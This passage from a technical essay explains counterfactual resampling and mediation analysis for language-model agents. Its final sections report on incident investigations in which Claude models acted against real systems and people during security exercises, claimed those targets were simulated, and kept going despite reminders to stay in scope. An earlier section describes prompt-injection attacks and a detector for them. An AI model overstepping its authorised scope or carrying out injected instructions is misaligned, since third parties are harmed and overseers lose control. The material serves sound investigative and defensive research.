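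The probabilities may also be uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on Gumbel-max counterfactuals for this case. If test runs showed only that one refund rate was between 0.75 and 0.85 and the other between 0.07 and 0.14, the 0.125 would become a range from 0.07/0.85 = 0.08 to 0.14/0.75 = 0.19.

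### Sharing noise to save runs

Shared noise has a use that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. An investigator who wants only the average effect of a change can run both versions of the agent with the same noise, so that less of the difference between them comes from luck. Corvelo Benz and colleagues express the gain for two outcomes $Y$ and $Y'$ as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{fresh}}(Y - Y') = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(Y - Y') + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(Y, Y').$$

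The average difference is the same with fresh or shared noise. Removing the pressing sentence at the decision lowers the refund rate from 0.8 to 0.5. The variance of this difference is 0.41 with fresh noise and 0.21 with shared noise, so about half as many runs give the same precision with shared noise. Shared noise helps most when the effect is small. For a change that lowers the rate from 0.80 to 0.78, it cuts the variance from 0.33 to 0.02, about 17-fold.

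Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by comparing language models on multiple-choice questions. Shared noise reduced the number of samples needed by 40% for two Llama models of different sizes and by up to 75% for closely related models, but made essentially no difference for very different ones. When the outcome is a single token, an investigator can read its probability directly, without sampling. Shared noise is more useful for long texts, but keeping the two versions aligned is also harder there.

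Chatzi and colleagues show how replayed noise can become misaligned with the text. Their model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve and replayed the same noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but then the wording shifted slightly, and Maeve ended up wishing for her lost love and getting him back. Each random draw is tied to a position in the text, so an extra word in one version shifts every later draw to a different word. Across 4,000 altered outputs, shared noise still kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

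*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in simulations, where one extra event shifts all the later draws, and proposes tying each draw to an event instead of a position. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, applies this to tool-using agents. Whether a call fails depends on the tool, the record it concerns and how often the agent has already made that call, so rewording the request doesn't change the outcome. The runs share only the tools' noise, and the agent's own sampling stays independent.

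In Sakib's setup, sharing removes the part of the variance in outcome differences that comes from the tools, but it doesn't always help the score-function estimator. In a small example, it reduced the variance of outcome differences by 9% while more than doubling the variance of the gradient. An agent trained with shared tool failures finished 5.1 percentage points ahead on average, but missed the preregistered target for faster learning.

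Shared noise is especially good at showing that a step had *no* effect. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) removes one agent's actions from a simulated firefighting team and compares the results. In 196 cases, the estimated credit didn't vary across 256 shared draws. With fresh noise, even an action that changed nothing can appear to help or hurt in a single comparison. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) similarly found that, without shared noise, a video-generating model produced random differences even in parts of the picture that the change could not have affected.

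The investigator must still be careful with statements about individual runs, because the share of runs that change depends on the noise model. With shared noise, removing the sentence at the decision switches 30% of runs from refund to no refund and none the other way. With fresh noise, 40% switch from refund to no refund and 10% switch the other way. The average effect is 0.30 in both cases.

### When a token changes its meaning

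*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) objects that token noise can carry over a preference for a token rather than for what the token means. In the paper's example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option "2", which means hiding. In another scene it meets a lion, and "2" now means facing the lion. The inferred noise favors the token "2", so the counterfactual makes a cautious agent more likely to be reckless.

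This can happen in the refund case too. Suppose the agent answers "1" for refund and "2" for escalate, but the numbers are reversed in the version with the current policy. The agent wrote "1", which had a probability of 0.8. In the new version, "1" means escalate and has a probability of 0.9. Stability then guarantees that the agent writes "1" again. Renumbering the options therefore changes the counterfactual chance of a refund from 0.125, the top of the possible range, to 0, the bottom.

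Pona and colleagues replace the token with a label for what the action means, such as "cautious" or "courageous". Their method infers the noise behind the observed label, predicts the label in the new situation, and then finds actions that fit it. If $s'$ is the new situation and $y'$ the predicted label, the last step gives action $a'$ the probability

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}.$$

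For the refund agent, the label could be "pays" or "doesn't pay". Gumbel noise on the label gives "pays" a probability of 0.125 however the menu is numbered, and the last step chooses among the ways of paying. The method works on closed models because it needs only samples, but it needs many samples.

Pona and colleagues tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games annotated for harmful behavior, and report illustrative cases. In one, the agent had chosen an action that caused physical harm. In the other scene, the new method raised the probability of harmful actions, while the token method raised the probability of whichever action had the same number as the original choice. The equations don't fully explain this result. They place the inferred noise in the labeling step, but in MACHIAVELLI the action fully determines the label, so there is no such noise to infer. Taken literally,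 the method would give the same answer as fresh sampling, so the reported shift must depend on a further assumption about the label's noise.

They also measured how often the most likely label changed in two text-generation tasks. In the first, they altered GPT2-XL to write biographies as if about women and tracked the person's profession. In the second, they changed the last word of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment and tracked the emotion of the continuation. The labels came from trained classifiers or from categories that another language model proposed.

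| Task and model | Labels | Changed, abstract method | Changed, token method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Professions | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Proposed by a model | 12% | 38% |
| Reddit comments, GPT2-XL | Emotions | 2% | 32% |
| Reddit comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotions | 5% | 37% |
| Reddit comments, GPT2-XL | Proposed by a model | 27% | 54% |
| Reddit comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Proposed by a model | 41% | 67% |

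The abstract method works as its designers intended, but these figures don't show that its counterfactuals are more accurate, because the test measures whether the label is preserved, which is what the method is designed to do. If the altered model would have given someone a different profession, a method that keeps the old one hides an effect of the alteration. The objection to token noise is still sound, because an investigator has to decide which features of a choice should carry over, and the sampler's noise doesn't determine which ones should.

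### What another request would have led to

An agent's tools can also behave randomly, and the investigator must carry that randomness over to the counterfactual run too. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that configures a mobile network. An operator makes a request in plain language, the agent sets up a base station, the network returns measurements, and the agent writes a report. Afterwards the operator may wonder what would have happened with a different request, such as one for fewer users.

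The method replays the agent's recorded Gumbel noise with the new request to get a new configuration. Nobody recorded the network's noise, so a neural network trained on simulated runs infers which conditions probably produced the original measurements. A simulator then applies the new configuration under those conditions, and the agent writes a new report with its original noise.

Farzaneh and colleagues could check the answers because their "real" network was itself a detailed simulation, which they reran with the new request and the same random seed. Over 100 test cases, the average error in data throughput was 0.15 with their method, 0.28 when they reran the detailed simulation with fresh noise, and 0.33 when they ran the simpler simulator with fresh noise. The simpler simulator was therefore more accurate with noise matched to the original run than the detailed simulation was with fresh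 noise. GPT-4, acting as judge, picked their method's report as closest to the true one in 92 cases. The test favored their method because the simulator was a simplified version of the system it imitated, and each run had only one configuration and one set of measurements.

The inferred conditions are uncertain, so the method can also produce several reports. Farzaneh and colleagues use past cases with known answers to decide which reports to keep and when to stop generating more. The operator chooses an acceptable error rate, and with high confidence, the resulting set will lack an adequate report no more often than that. For the refund agent, a snapshot of the original search index can replace the simulator, so the investigator has to infer only the agent's own noise.

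## How much of a cause passes through a tool call or a reasoning step?

The pressing sentence raises the refund rate by 0.38, partly through the search and partly through the decision. A developer who could hide the customer's wording from the search step would want to know how many wrongful refunds that would prevent.

Mediation analysis measures such routes separately. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives a typical medical question: how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks does not pass through high blood pressure? A step that carries part of an effect, such as blood pressure or the fetched policy, is a mediator.

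### Direct and indirect effects

Let $M(x)$ be the policy that the search returns when the message is $x$, and let $y(x, m)$ be the outcome when the message is $x$ and the agent reads policy $m$. An ordinary run with the sentence gives $y(1, M(1))$, and one without it gives $y(0, M(0))$. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the two routes by combining a message from one of these worlds with a mediator from the other:

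$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= \mathbb{E}[y(1, M(1))] - \mathbb{E}[y(0, M(0))] \\
\text{natural direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}[y(1, M(0))] - \mathbb{E}[y(0, M(0))] \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= \mathbb{E}[y(0, M(1))] - \mathbb{E}[y(0, M(0))]
\end{aligned}$$

The natural direct effect is the change in the agent's behavior when we add the sentence but keep the policy that the search would have returned without it. The natural indirect effect is the change when we leave the sentence out but supply the policy that the search would have returned with it.

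A simpler method is to fix one policy and compare the two messages. This gives the controlled direct effect, which is 0.30 with the outdated policy and 0.05 with the current one. It's the right number for a developer whose index will hold only that policy, but subtracting it from the total effect doesn't give an indirect effect. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that the remainder can be nonzero even when the cause has no influence on the mediator. Suppose the search returned the outdated policy 20% of the time whatever the customer wrote. The sentence's total effect would then be 0.10, and its controlled direct effect under the current policy would be 0.05. The remaining 0.05 would look like an indirect effect, although the sentence hadn't changed what the search returned.

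### Pairing a message with another run's search

No ordinary run produces $y(1, M(0))$, because the sentence is either in the message or not. An investigator who can restore the agent's state can build this case by replay. They run the agent on the message without the sentence until the search returns, copy the query and its result into a transcript whose message contains the sentence, and let the agent continue. Repeating this with a fresh search each time gives the average. The refund case has four such pairings:

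| Message at the search | Message at the decision | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | With the sentence | 0.52 |
| Without it | With the sentence | 0.24 |
| With the sentence | Without it | 0.32 |
| Without it | Without it | 0.14 |

The second row is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, and the third is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10, and the natural indirect effect is 0.32 − 0.14 = 0.18.

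In a medical study, these figures would rest on several assumptions that nobody can fully check. Some of them hold automatically here because the investigator chooses both the message the agent gets and the policy it reads. No hidden factor can therefore influence both the message and the refund, or both the policy and the refund.

Another assumption is that the randomness deciding which policy the search returns in the world without the sentence is independent of the randomness deciding the refund in the world with it. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* notes that Pearl's model implies this kind of independence. The assumption is hard to defend for patients, whose constitution may affect both their blood pressure and their heart, but it holds by design for an agent that draws fresh random numbers for every token.

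Controlling the message and the policy doesn't guarantee that a pasted document affects the agent like one it fetched itself. The agent might notice, for instance, that the document doesn't fit the query above it, which is a good reason to move the query and document together. An easy test is to pair each message with searches from other runs on the same message, which should reproduce the ordinary rates of 0.52 and 0.14.

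Suppose the agent writes a note before searching, such as "The customer sounds desperate", and the note influences both the query and the decision. The sentence then affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that the data then no longer determine the natural effects, even if the investigator can see every note. Those effects depend on which note the agent would have written in the *same* run without the sentence, and this depends on the noise model, like the single-run counterfactuals in the previous section. Replay can still estimate the interventional effects, in which the mediator is a random draw from its distribution under the other message. But these add up only to an analogue of the total effect, and the test with same-message searches can fail too. If the investigator doesn't need to separate the note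 from the search, it is simpler to change both together and treat them as one mediator.

### Where to count the interaction

The direct effect of 0.10 and the indirect effect of 0.18 add up to 0.28. The remaining 0.10 comes from the sentence and the outdated policy acting together. The sentence raises the refund probability by 0.30 when the agent reads the outdated policy but by 0.05 when it reads the current one, a difference of 0.25. The sentence also raises the probability that the agent reads the outdated policy by 0.40, so the interaction adds 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10.

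Interactions can even account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, about a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein affects the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though taking the drug treats the disease.

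Many analyses report only two parts, so the interaction has to go into one of them. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out both ways of doing this:

| Split | Direct | Through the policy | Share through the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction counted as indirect | 0.10 | 0.28 | 74% |
| Interaction counted as direct | 0.20 | 0.18 | 47% |

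So an investigator could truthfully report either that most of the sentence's effect went through the search or that most of it didn't, depending on the split. The first split measures the direct effect starting from a message without the sentence. The second starts from a message with the sentence and removes the sentence at the decision, which lowers the refund rate from 0.52 to 0.32.

The developer's choice depends on the planned repair. Hiding the sentence from the search step alone lowers the refund rate from 0.52 to 0.24, preventing 28 refunds per hundred runs. Hiding it from the decision alone prevents 20. Doing both prevents 38 rather than 48, because 10 of the refunds need both routes and either repair stops them. If no particular repair is planned, it's better to report all three parts.

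*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a finer split, due to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, that also divides the direct effect of 0.10. The two parts are the controlled effect at a reference value of the mediator and a second interaction term. They are 0.05 and 0.05 if the reference is the current policy, but 0.30 and −0.20 if it is the outdated one, so these numbers mean little unless one policy is a natural reference.

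Measuring the interaction also takes many runs, since its estimate combines the errors from all four pairings. Its standard error is about 0.09 with 100 runs of each pairing, which is too large to distinguish an interaction of 0.10 from zero, and about 0.03 with 1,000 runs of each.

### Moving reasoning to another prompt

Written reasoning can be a mediator too. Macar and colleagues moved reasoning written with a hint into prompts without the hint, which they call a form of causal mediation analysis. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, with or without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by over 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one response that gave the hinted answer without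 ever mentioning the hint. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence in turn, placed each partial text under the question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

In the notation above, each cut estimates $y(0, M(1))$, where the mediator is the reasoning so far. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted text got longer, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The bias was subtle enough that the unhinted model didn't immediately backtrack when it continued the text. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought in this kind of reasoning, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. Macar and colleagues call the result "nudged reasoning", in which a hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

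The rising curves probably exaggerate how much of the hint's effect passes through the text, because Macar and colleagues chose responses that had ended in the hinted answer. In the refund case, transplanting searches only from runs that ended in a refund raises the share containing the outdated policy from 60% to 92%, and the refund rate under the unpressed message from 0.32 to 0.47. The indirect effect then appears to be 0.33 instead of its true value, 0.18. Selection can produce an apparent effect even when the cause is absent, since searches from refund runs that never contained the sentence would still raise the rate from 0.14 to 0.37. A fair control for the hint would be unhinted reasoning that happened to reach the same wrong answer. The opposite transplant, which puts unhinted reasoning under a hinted question, would measure the direct effect.

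In a more extreme transplant, the prompt and the reasoning described different situations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze with a key and a locked door. They took 396 pairs of decisions where the original moves differed, combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from the other, and forced the model to choose a move at once. The model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. The first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce this result. The reasoning text strongly affects an immediate choice, but the effect on a full run could be smaller, because the maze was still in the prompt and a model allowed to continue reasoning might have detected the mismatch.

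### Does an edited result reach the tool?

Agents often write down an intermediate result, such as a checklist, and then act on it. If a person corrects the checklist, the action should change accordingly. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain*, using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight checklist items true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum of the marks. They flipped some of the marks, left the student's answer unchanged, and asked the model for the grade again.

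They scored how often the model's answer agreed with its own intermediate result before the edit, and how often it agreed both before and after. Averaging their results over all twelve models gives the following rates:

| Task | Agrees before the edit | Agrees after the edit | Agrees both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking claims against tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
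| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by the gap between the first and last columns, which is 18 to 24 percentage points on three tasks and 7 on the fourth. This gap cannot be negative, and ordinary mistakes enlarge it. A model that added up its checklist correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors before and after the edit, would show a gap of 16 points even if it always relied on the checklist. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and shows little loss in grading but a real loss in fact-checking and program prediction.

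On programs, agreement between a model's prediction and its own step-by-step trace fell most for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, from 74% before the edit to 17% after. Evidently the model could work out the output directly from the code, which let much of the input's influence bypass the trace. The larger models did comparatively well in grading, where the model needs the checklist to compute the total.

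In a second experiment, a tool applied the rule, and the model only had to pass the intermediate result to it as an argument. The gap fell below 0.03 in most of the combinations of eight models and four tasks. The main exceptions in grading were two small models, with gaps of 0.26 and 0.18. (The gaps before this change are uncertain. The discussion of this experiment puts the largest at 0.63, for Qwen3-8B on fact-checking, but the main results list 0.41 for the same model and task.)

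An edited result therefore usually reaches the tool argument. The tool receives only its argument, so the original input can't affect the answer directly, and the model only has to copy the edited text. The result isn't evidence that the models came to trust that text more. This design is useful for anyone building an agent whose decisions people need to correct.

### Instructions hidden in a tool result

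In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent reads them through an ordinary tool. The attacker's text reaches the agent only through the tool result, so removing it there should remove its whole effect. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide whether an agent's next action comes from the user or from an attacker. Just after a tool result enters the context, the system reruns the next step without executing any calls. Across these reruns, it either keeps the user's request $u$ or replaces it with a fixed probe $u'$ that asks whether the result is trying to control the agent. It also either keeps the tool result $r$ or replaces it with a copy $r'$ without the suspicious instructions.

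If $p(u, r)$ is the share of reruns that propose the pending action again, and $q$ is the same share for the action that the probe elicited, the four scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
S^L &= p(u, r) - p(u, r'), & S^M &= q(u', r) - q(u', r'), \\
S^U &= p(u, r) - p(u', r), & S^R &= p(u, r') - p(u', r').
\end{aligned}$$

The most direct evidence is $S^L$, which is computed by keeping the user's request and cleaning only the tool result. The system raises an alarm if $S^L$ and $S^M$ are both positive, or if $S^U$ and $S^M$ show control shifting toward the tool results over three steps. It can also detect when the agent acts on an instruction that an attacker planted earlier. In one test, a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's email. $S^L$ was 0 while the agent looked up a contact and created an event, as the user had asked, and rose to 1 when the agent was about to read the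 email.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, none of 949 attacks succeeded against any of three models, compared with average success rates of 26 to 39% without a defense. The system wrongly intervened on 2 to 5% of 97 harmless tasks. When attacks unfolded over many steps or passed through the agent's memory, however, 11 of 96 succeeded, and the system intervened in 9 of 96 harmless runs.

Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks against the method. Two of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent still succeeded, and both presented a false recipient as an ordinary-looking fact instead of an instruction. The outdated refund policy similarly contains no instruction to ignore anyone, so the cleaning step would probably leave it in place. $S^L$ would then be zero, despite the document's large effect on the refund.

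### The decision to call a tool

The mediator can also be an activation, a vector of numbers inside the model. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) treats activation patching as another name for causal mediation analysis. In activation patching, the investigator runs the model on two prompts, saves the activations, then reruns the first prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the second. The result is $y(0, M(1))$ again. A forward pass normally has no random draws, so $M(1)$ is a definite vector and the assumption about random draws in the two worlds isn't needed.

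In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) applied this to Qwen3-8B, which begins every tool call with a special token. They built pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. Copying the activation at layer 24 and the last prompt position from a "write" prompt to its "discuss" partner produced a tool call in every held-out pair. This result is less surprising given that the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear contrast and that, by layer 24, the last position holds much of what determines the next token.

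The average difference between the two activations is more informative. With $h^{\text{call}}_i$ and $h^{\text{text}}_i$ as the activations for pair $i$, it is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\bigl(h^{\text{call}}_i - h^{\text{text}}_i\bigr).$$

Gong and colleagues added or subtracted this vector in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of turns where the model would have answered in text. A random vector of the same length changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

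The experiments suggest that "discuss" suppresses the tool call, rather than "write" triggering it. With a neutral request, the probability of a call was already 0.85, because the instructions on how to format a tool call make the model likely to use one. Verbs like "discuss" lowered it to 0.004. Switching off the five internal features that contributed most to the suppression raised the call rate on those prompts from zero to 25.5%.

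Patches don't always work this well. Okcu and colleagues could predict how settled their model was on a move from its activations at one point in its reasoning. But pushing those activations toward a chosen move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Predicting a quantity from an activation therefore doesn't establish that changing the activation will change the action.

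### Letting the rest of the run respond

Gong and colleagues scored only the first token of the model's reply. They didn't test whether the induced calls chose a suitable tool, had valid arguments or completed the task. A change in that token's logit is an effect on one choice, and later steps can shrink or greatly amplify that effect.

Suppose a patch lowers the probability that the agent gives a refund at its first decision from 0.8 to 0.4. When the agent doesn't give a refund, it searches again and then gives one 52% of the time. The refund rate for whole runs falls from 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.90 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.71, a drop of 0.19 instead of 0.40. The investigator has to regenerate everything after the patch to measure this drop.

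Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had two models regenerate their reasoning after changing their activations. A simple classifier could usually predict from the activations whether a model would call a tool before it wrote any reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the strongest push toward the opposite choice changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Pushing along an unrelated vector changed none. The new reasoning often justified the new choice. For example, when asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally explained that it couldn't. After the push, it justified setting the volume to 100 and did so.

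The model seems to decide first and reason afterward. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the push while the model wrote, so it could also have acted directly on the final choice. Inserting the altered reasoning into a model without the push would show how much of the effect passes through the text.

Changes can also build up between agents. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play ten-round games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each player sending a one-sentence message before every move. Each move becomes part of the history that both players read in the next round. Lorè and colleagues warn that intervening on one logit without regenerating the later play can miss the consequences for the game.

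In one experiment, researchers found a direction in the activations that separates messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones, removed it whenever an agent chose a move, and replayed the whole game. Removing it at layer 22 of a Qwen model raised the rate at which agents switched moves between rounds from 6% to 70%. Each choice was still nearly certain, with an average entropy of 0.125, compared with 0.693 for an even choice between two moves. Checking only the model's confidence at one move would therefore have given little sign that the agents had started to alternate. The experiment did not test removing a random direction for comparison, so it shows that the game is sensitive to this change but not that a random direction would have had less effect.

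## What did resampling show after real incidents?

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models acted against real outside systems during security exercises meant to involve only simulated ones. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, a configuration error had given the models internet access, although they were told in their instructions that they had none. In a separate exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who were not part of the exercise.

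In their reasoning, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had often written that the internet they could reach was a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this as a sign that the models had believed it, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. If believing the internet was simulated did explain the models' behavior, good evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them, and resampling can test this.

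### Changing what the model had just read

The investigators cut a transcript at a chosen action, edited the last tool result or inserted a new one, and let the model continue. When a continuation lasted several turns, another Claude model wrote the tool results. A language model then graded whether the agent still took the action under study.

Anthropic resampled Mythos 5's run of about 1,880 actions from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, just before it committed to the plan that led to the harm. Anthropic added signs, such as certificate details, that the target was either real or fake. At action 67, the model wrote that the target was or might be real in 88% of continuations with signs of a real target, up from about 11%, but the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45%. At action 58, that rate was between 74% and 89% whichever signs the model saw.

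The 88% includes very hedged statements, so it doesn't establish that the model was indifferent to whether its targets were real. In one, the model wrote that the system looked real "or a very complete simulation" and went ahead. The investigators also measured how often the model acknowledged that its actions might affect real people or systems. With both cuts combined, it did so in 17% of continuations after signs of a real system, 10% with no edit and 3% after signs of a fake one, and the first two figures are within each other's margin of error. Signs of a real system therefore led the model to mention that the system might be real, but not to concede much more.

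A single unambiguous line had a much larger effect. When the tool result stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never took its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model was not wholly indifferent to whether the system was real, but it seems to have continued whenever the evidence left it some room to call the system simulated.

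The refund agent could behave the same way. Suppose an old logo on the outdated policy led the agent to write "this may be out of date" in most runs but left the refund rate at 0.8, while a line reading "expired, do not use" lowered the rate to 0.1. The agent can evidently act on the policy's age, but writing down a doubt isn't enough to make it do so. An investigator who read only the reasoning might assume that the doubt influenced the decision.

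### The pull of the model's own actions

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already started. To test this, the investigators inserted a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs. When the reminder came one, two or three turns earlier, the model stopped in 55%, 45% and 40% of runs, respectively. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The investigators call this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

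These figures don't show how well an early reminder would work in practice. If the turns after the reminder came from the original recording, as the description suggests, the model that wrote them had never seen the reminder. The transcript then shows an agent apparently ignoring the reminder, which may encourage the model to continue. In a live run, the reminder would at first have been the last message, and about nine runs in ten would probably have ended there. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the model's actions after the reminder from the effect of the reminder being further back in the transcript. Adding three harmless turns after the reminder instead would show whether the model's actions matter.

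The model's history also seems to have affected how it read new evidence. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated only three results (1%) as real in its reasoning. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

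Little of the gap arises because the copies had to answer a question that the model in the run could ignore, since the model called a result simulated far more often than it ignored the question. A stronger objection is that the copies hadn't read the instructions, which said there was no internet access and so gave the model in the run a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. That could excuse some early misreadings, but it hardly excuses dismissing nearly every sign that the results were real over such a long run.

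Follow-up questions at different points in the run gave similar results. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250, and it fell to nearly zero after the program around the model first replaced its history with a summary. After the second replacement, it rose again to about 40%. We would expect this rebound if the detailed record of its own actions had been sustaining the model's claim, but then the first replacement should also have raised the figure.

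### Similar incidents with different causes

Claude Opus 4.7 had also acted against a real company, but it stated in its reasoning that the company was real. When asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it also said that it had authorization. This suggests that evidence that the company is real should make no difference to Opus 4.7, while evidence about permission should, and Anthropic tested both predictions.

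| Edit to the transcript | Only read from the target | Also altered, scanned or tried to bypass something | Any contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the target forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Here the written reasoning pointed to the right cause, but only 1.5% of reruns included any question about who owned the target or whether the model had authorization. An investigator reading the transcript would therefore have seen the model's assumption that it had permission, but no sign of how easily that assumption could be overturned.

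The research model's run appeared to end well, with the model recognizing the name of a real company, declaring it out of scope and stopping. When the investigators restarted the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the recorded ending was probably lucky. It was less lucky if runs that continue past ten actions often stop later. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But Anthropic points out that the decisions may be closely related, in which case a model that doesn't stop early might never stop.

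Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one lowered the rate from 5.5% to zero. The investigators also wrote the beginning of the model's next piece of reasoning. When they wrote that the environment was real, the model backed off every time, and when they wrote that it was simulated, it never did. With neutral text, it backed off 14% of the time, so adding any text may have had some effect. The size of the effect is surprising because the inserted sentences are off-policy, and handwritten sentences affected models only weakly in the blackmail experiments.

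Another edit changed the model's options instead of its evidence, by adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When resampled from the point where its original target had gone offline, the model gave up within four turns in every run. From a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. This may be the most useful of these results for someone designing such exercises, because it identifies a cause that is easy to remove.

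### Rewriting the summary of a run

AISI's researchers were more cautious about their own incident from the start. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in August they did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside AISI's own study, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

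Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the most serious of these runs for AISI. They used the original exercise's process to summarize the model's history just before a key harmful action, then edited the summary rather than individual tool results. First they replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for people. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the person the model was targeting was real, had no link to the exercise and was out of scope. Each model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools. They tested ten models, running 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model. In separate branches, they asked the models directly about the target.

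With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it went on to attempt or prepare a further attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly forbade attacking, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition clearly reduced this behavior far more than the 16 clarifications had.

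This is stronger evidence than the September experiment that admitting harm doesn't stop the model. In that experiment, Mythos 5 rarely conceded that its actions might affect anyone. Here it conceded this when asked, but still went on when nobody asked. The gap between what models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often said yes in situations where they attacked. When asked only whether the target was a real person, three models showed a clear gap (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

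The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether plain facts can stop Mythos 5. One line stopped it in September, but 16 clarifications did not in October. Placement may explain the difference. The September line was in the latest tool result, immediately before the next action. The October clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps, and the model then had up to 50 turns in which its own new actions could outweigh them. Nobody has tested this explanation by moving the same sentence from one place to the other.

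Järviniemi and colleagues found signs that the model's answers changed as it acted. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, they asked Mythos 5 about its target after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the person was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this, because another model judged that the tool results pointed away from any link to the exercise in 18 of the runs and toward a link in only one.

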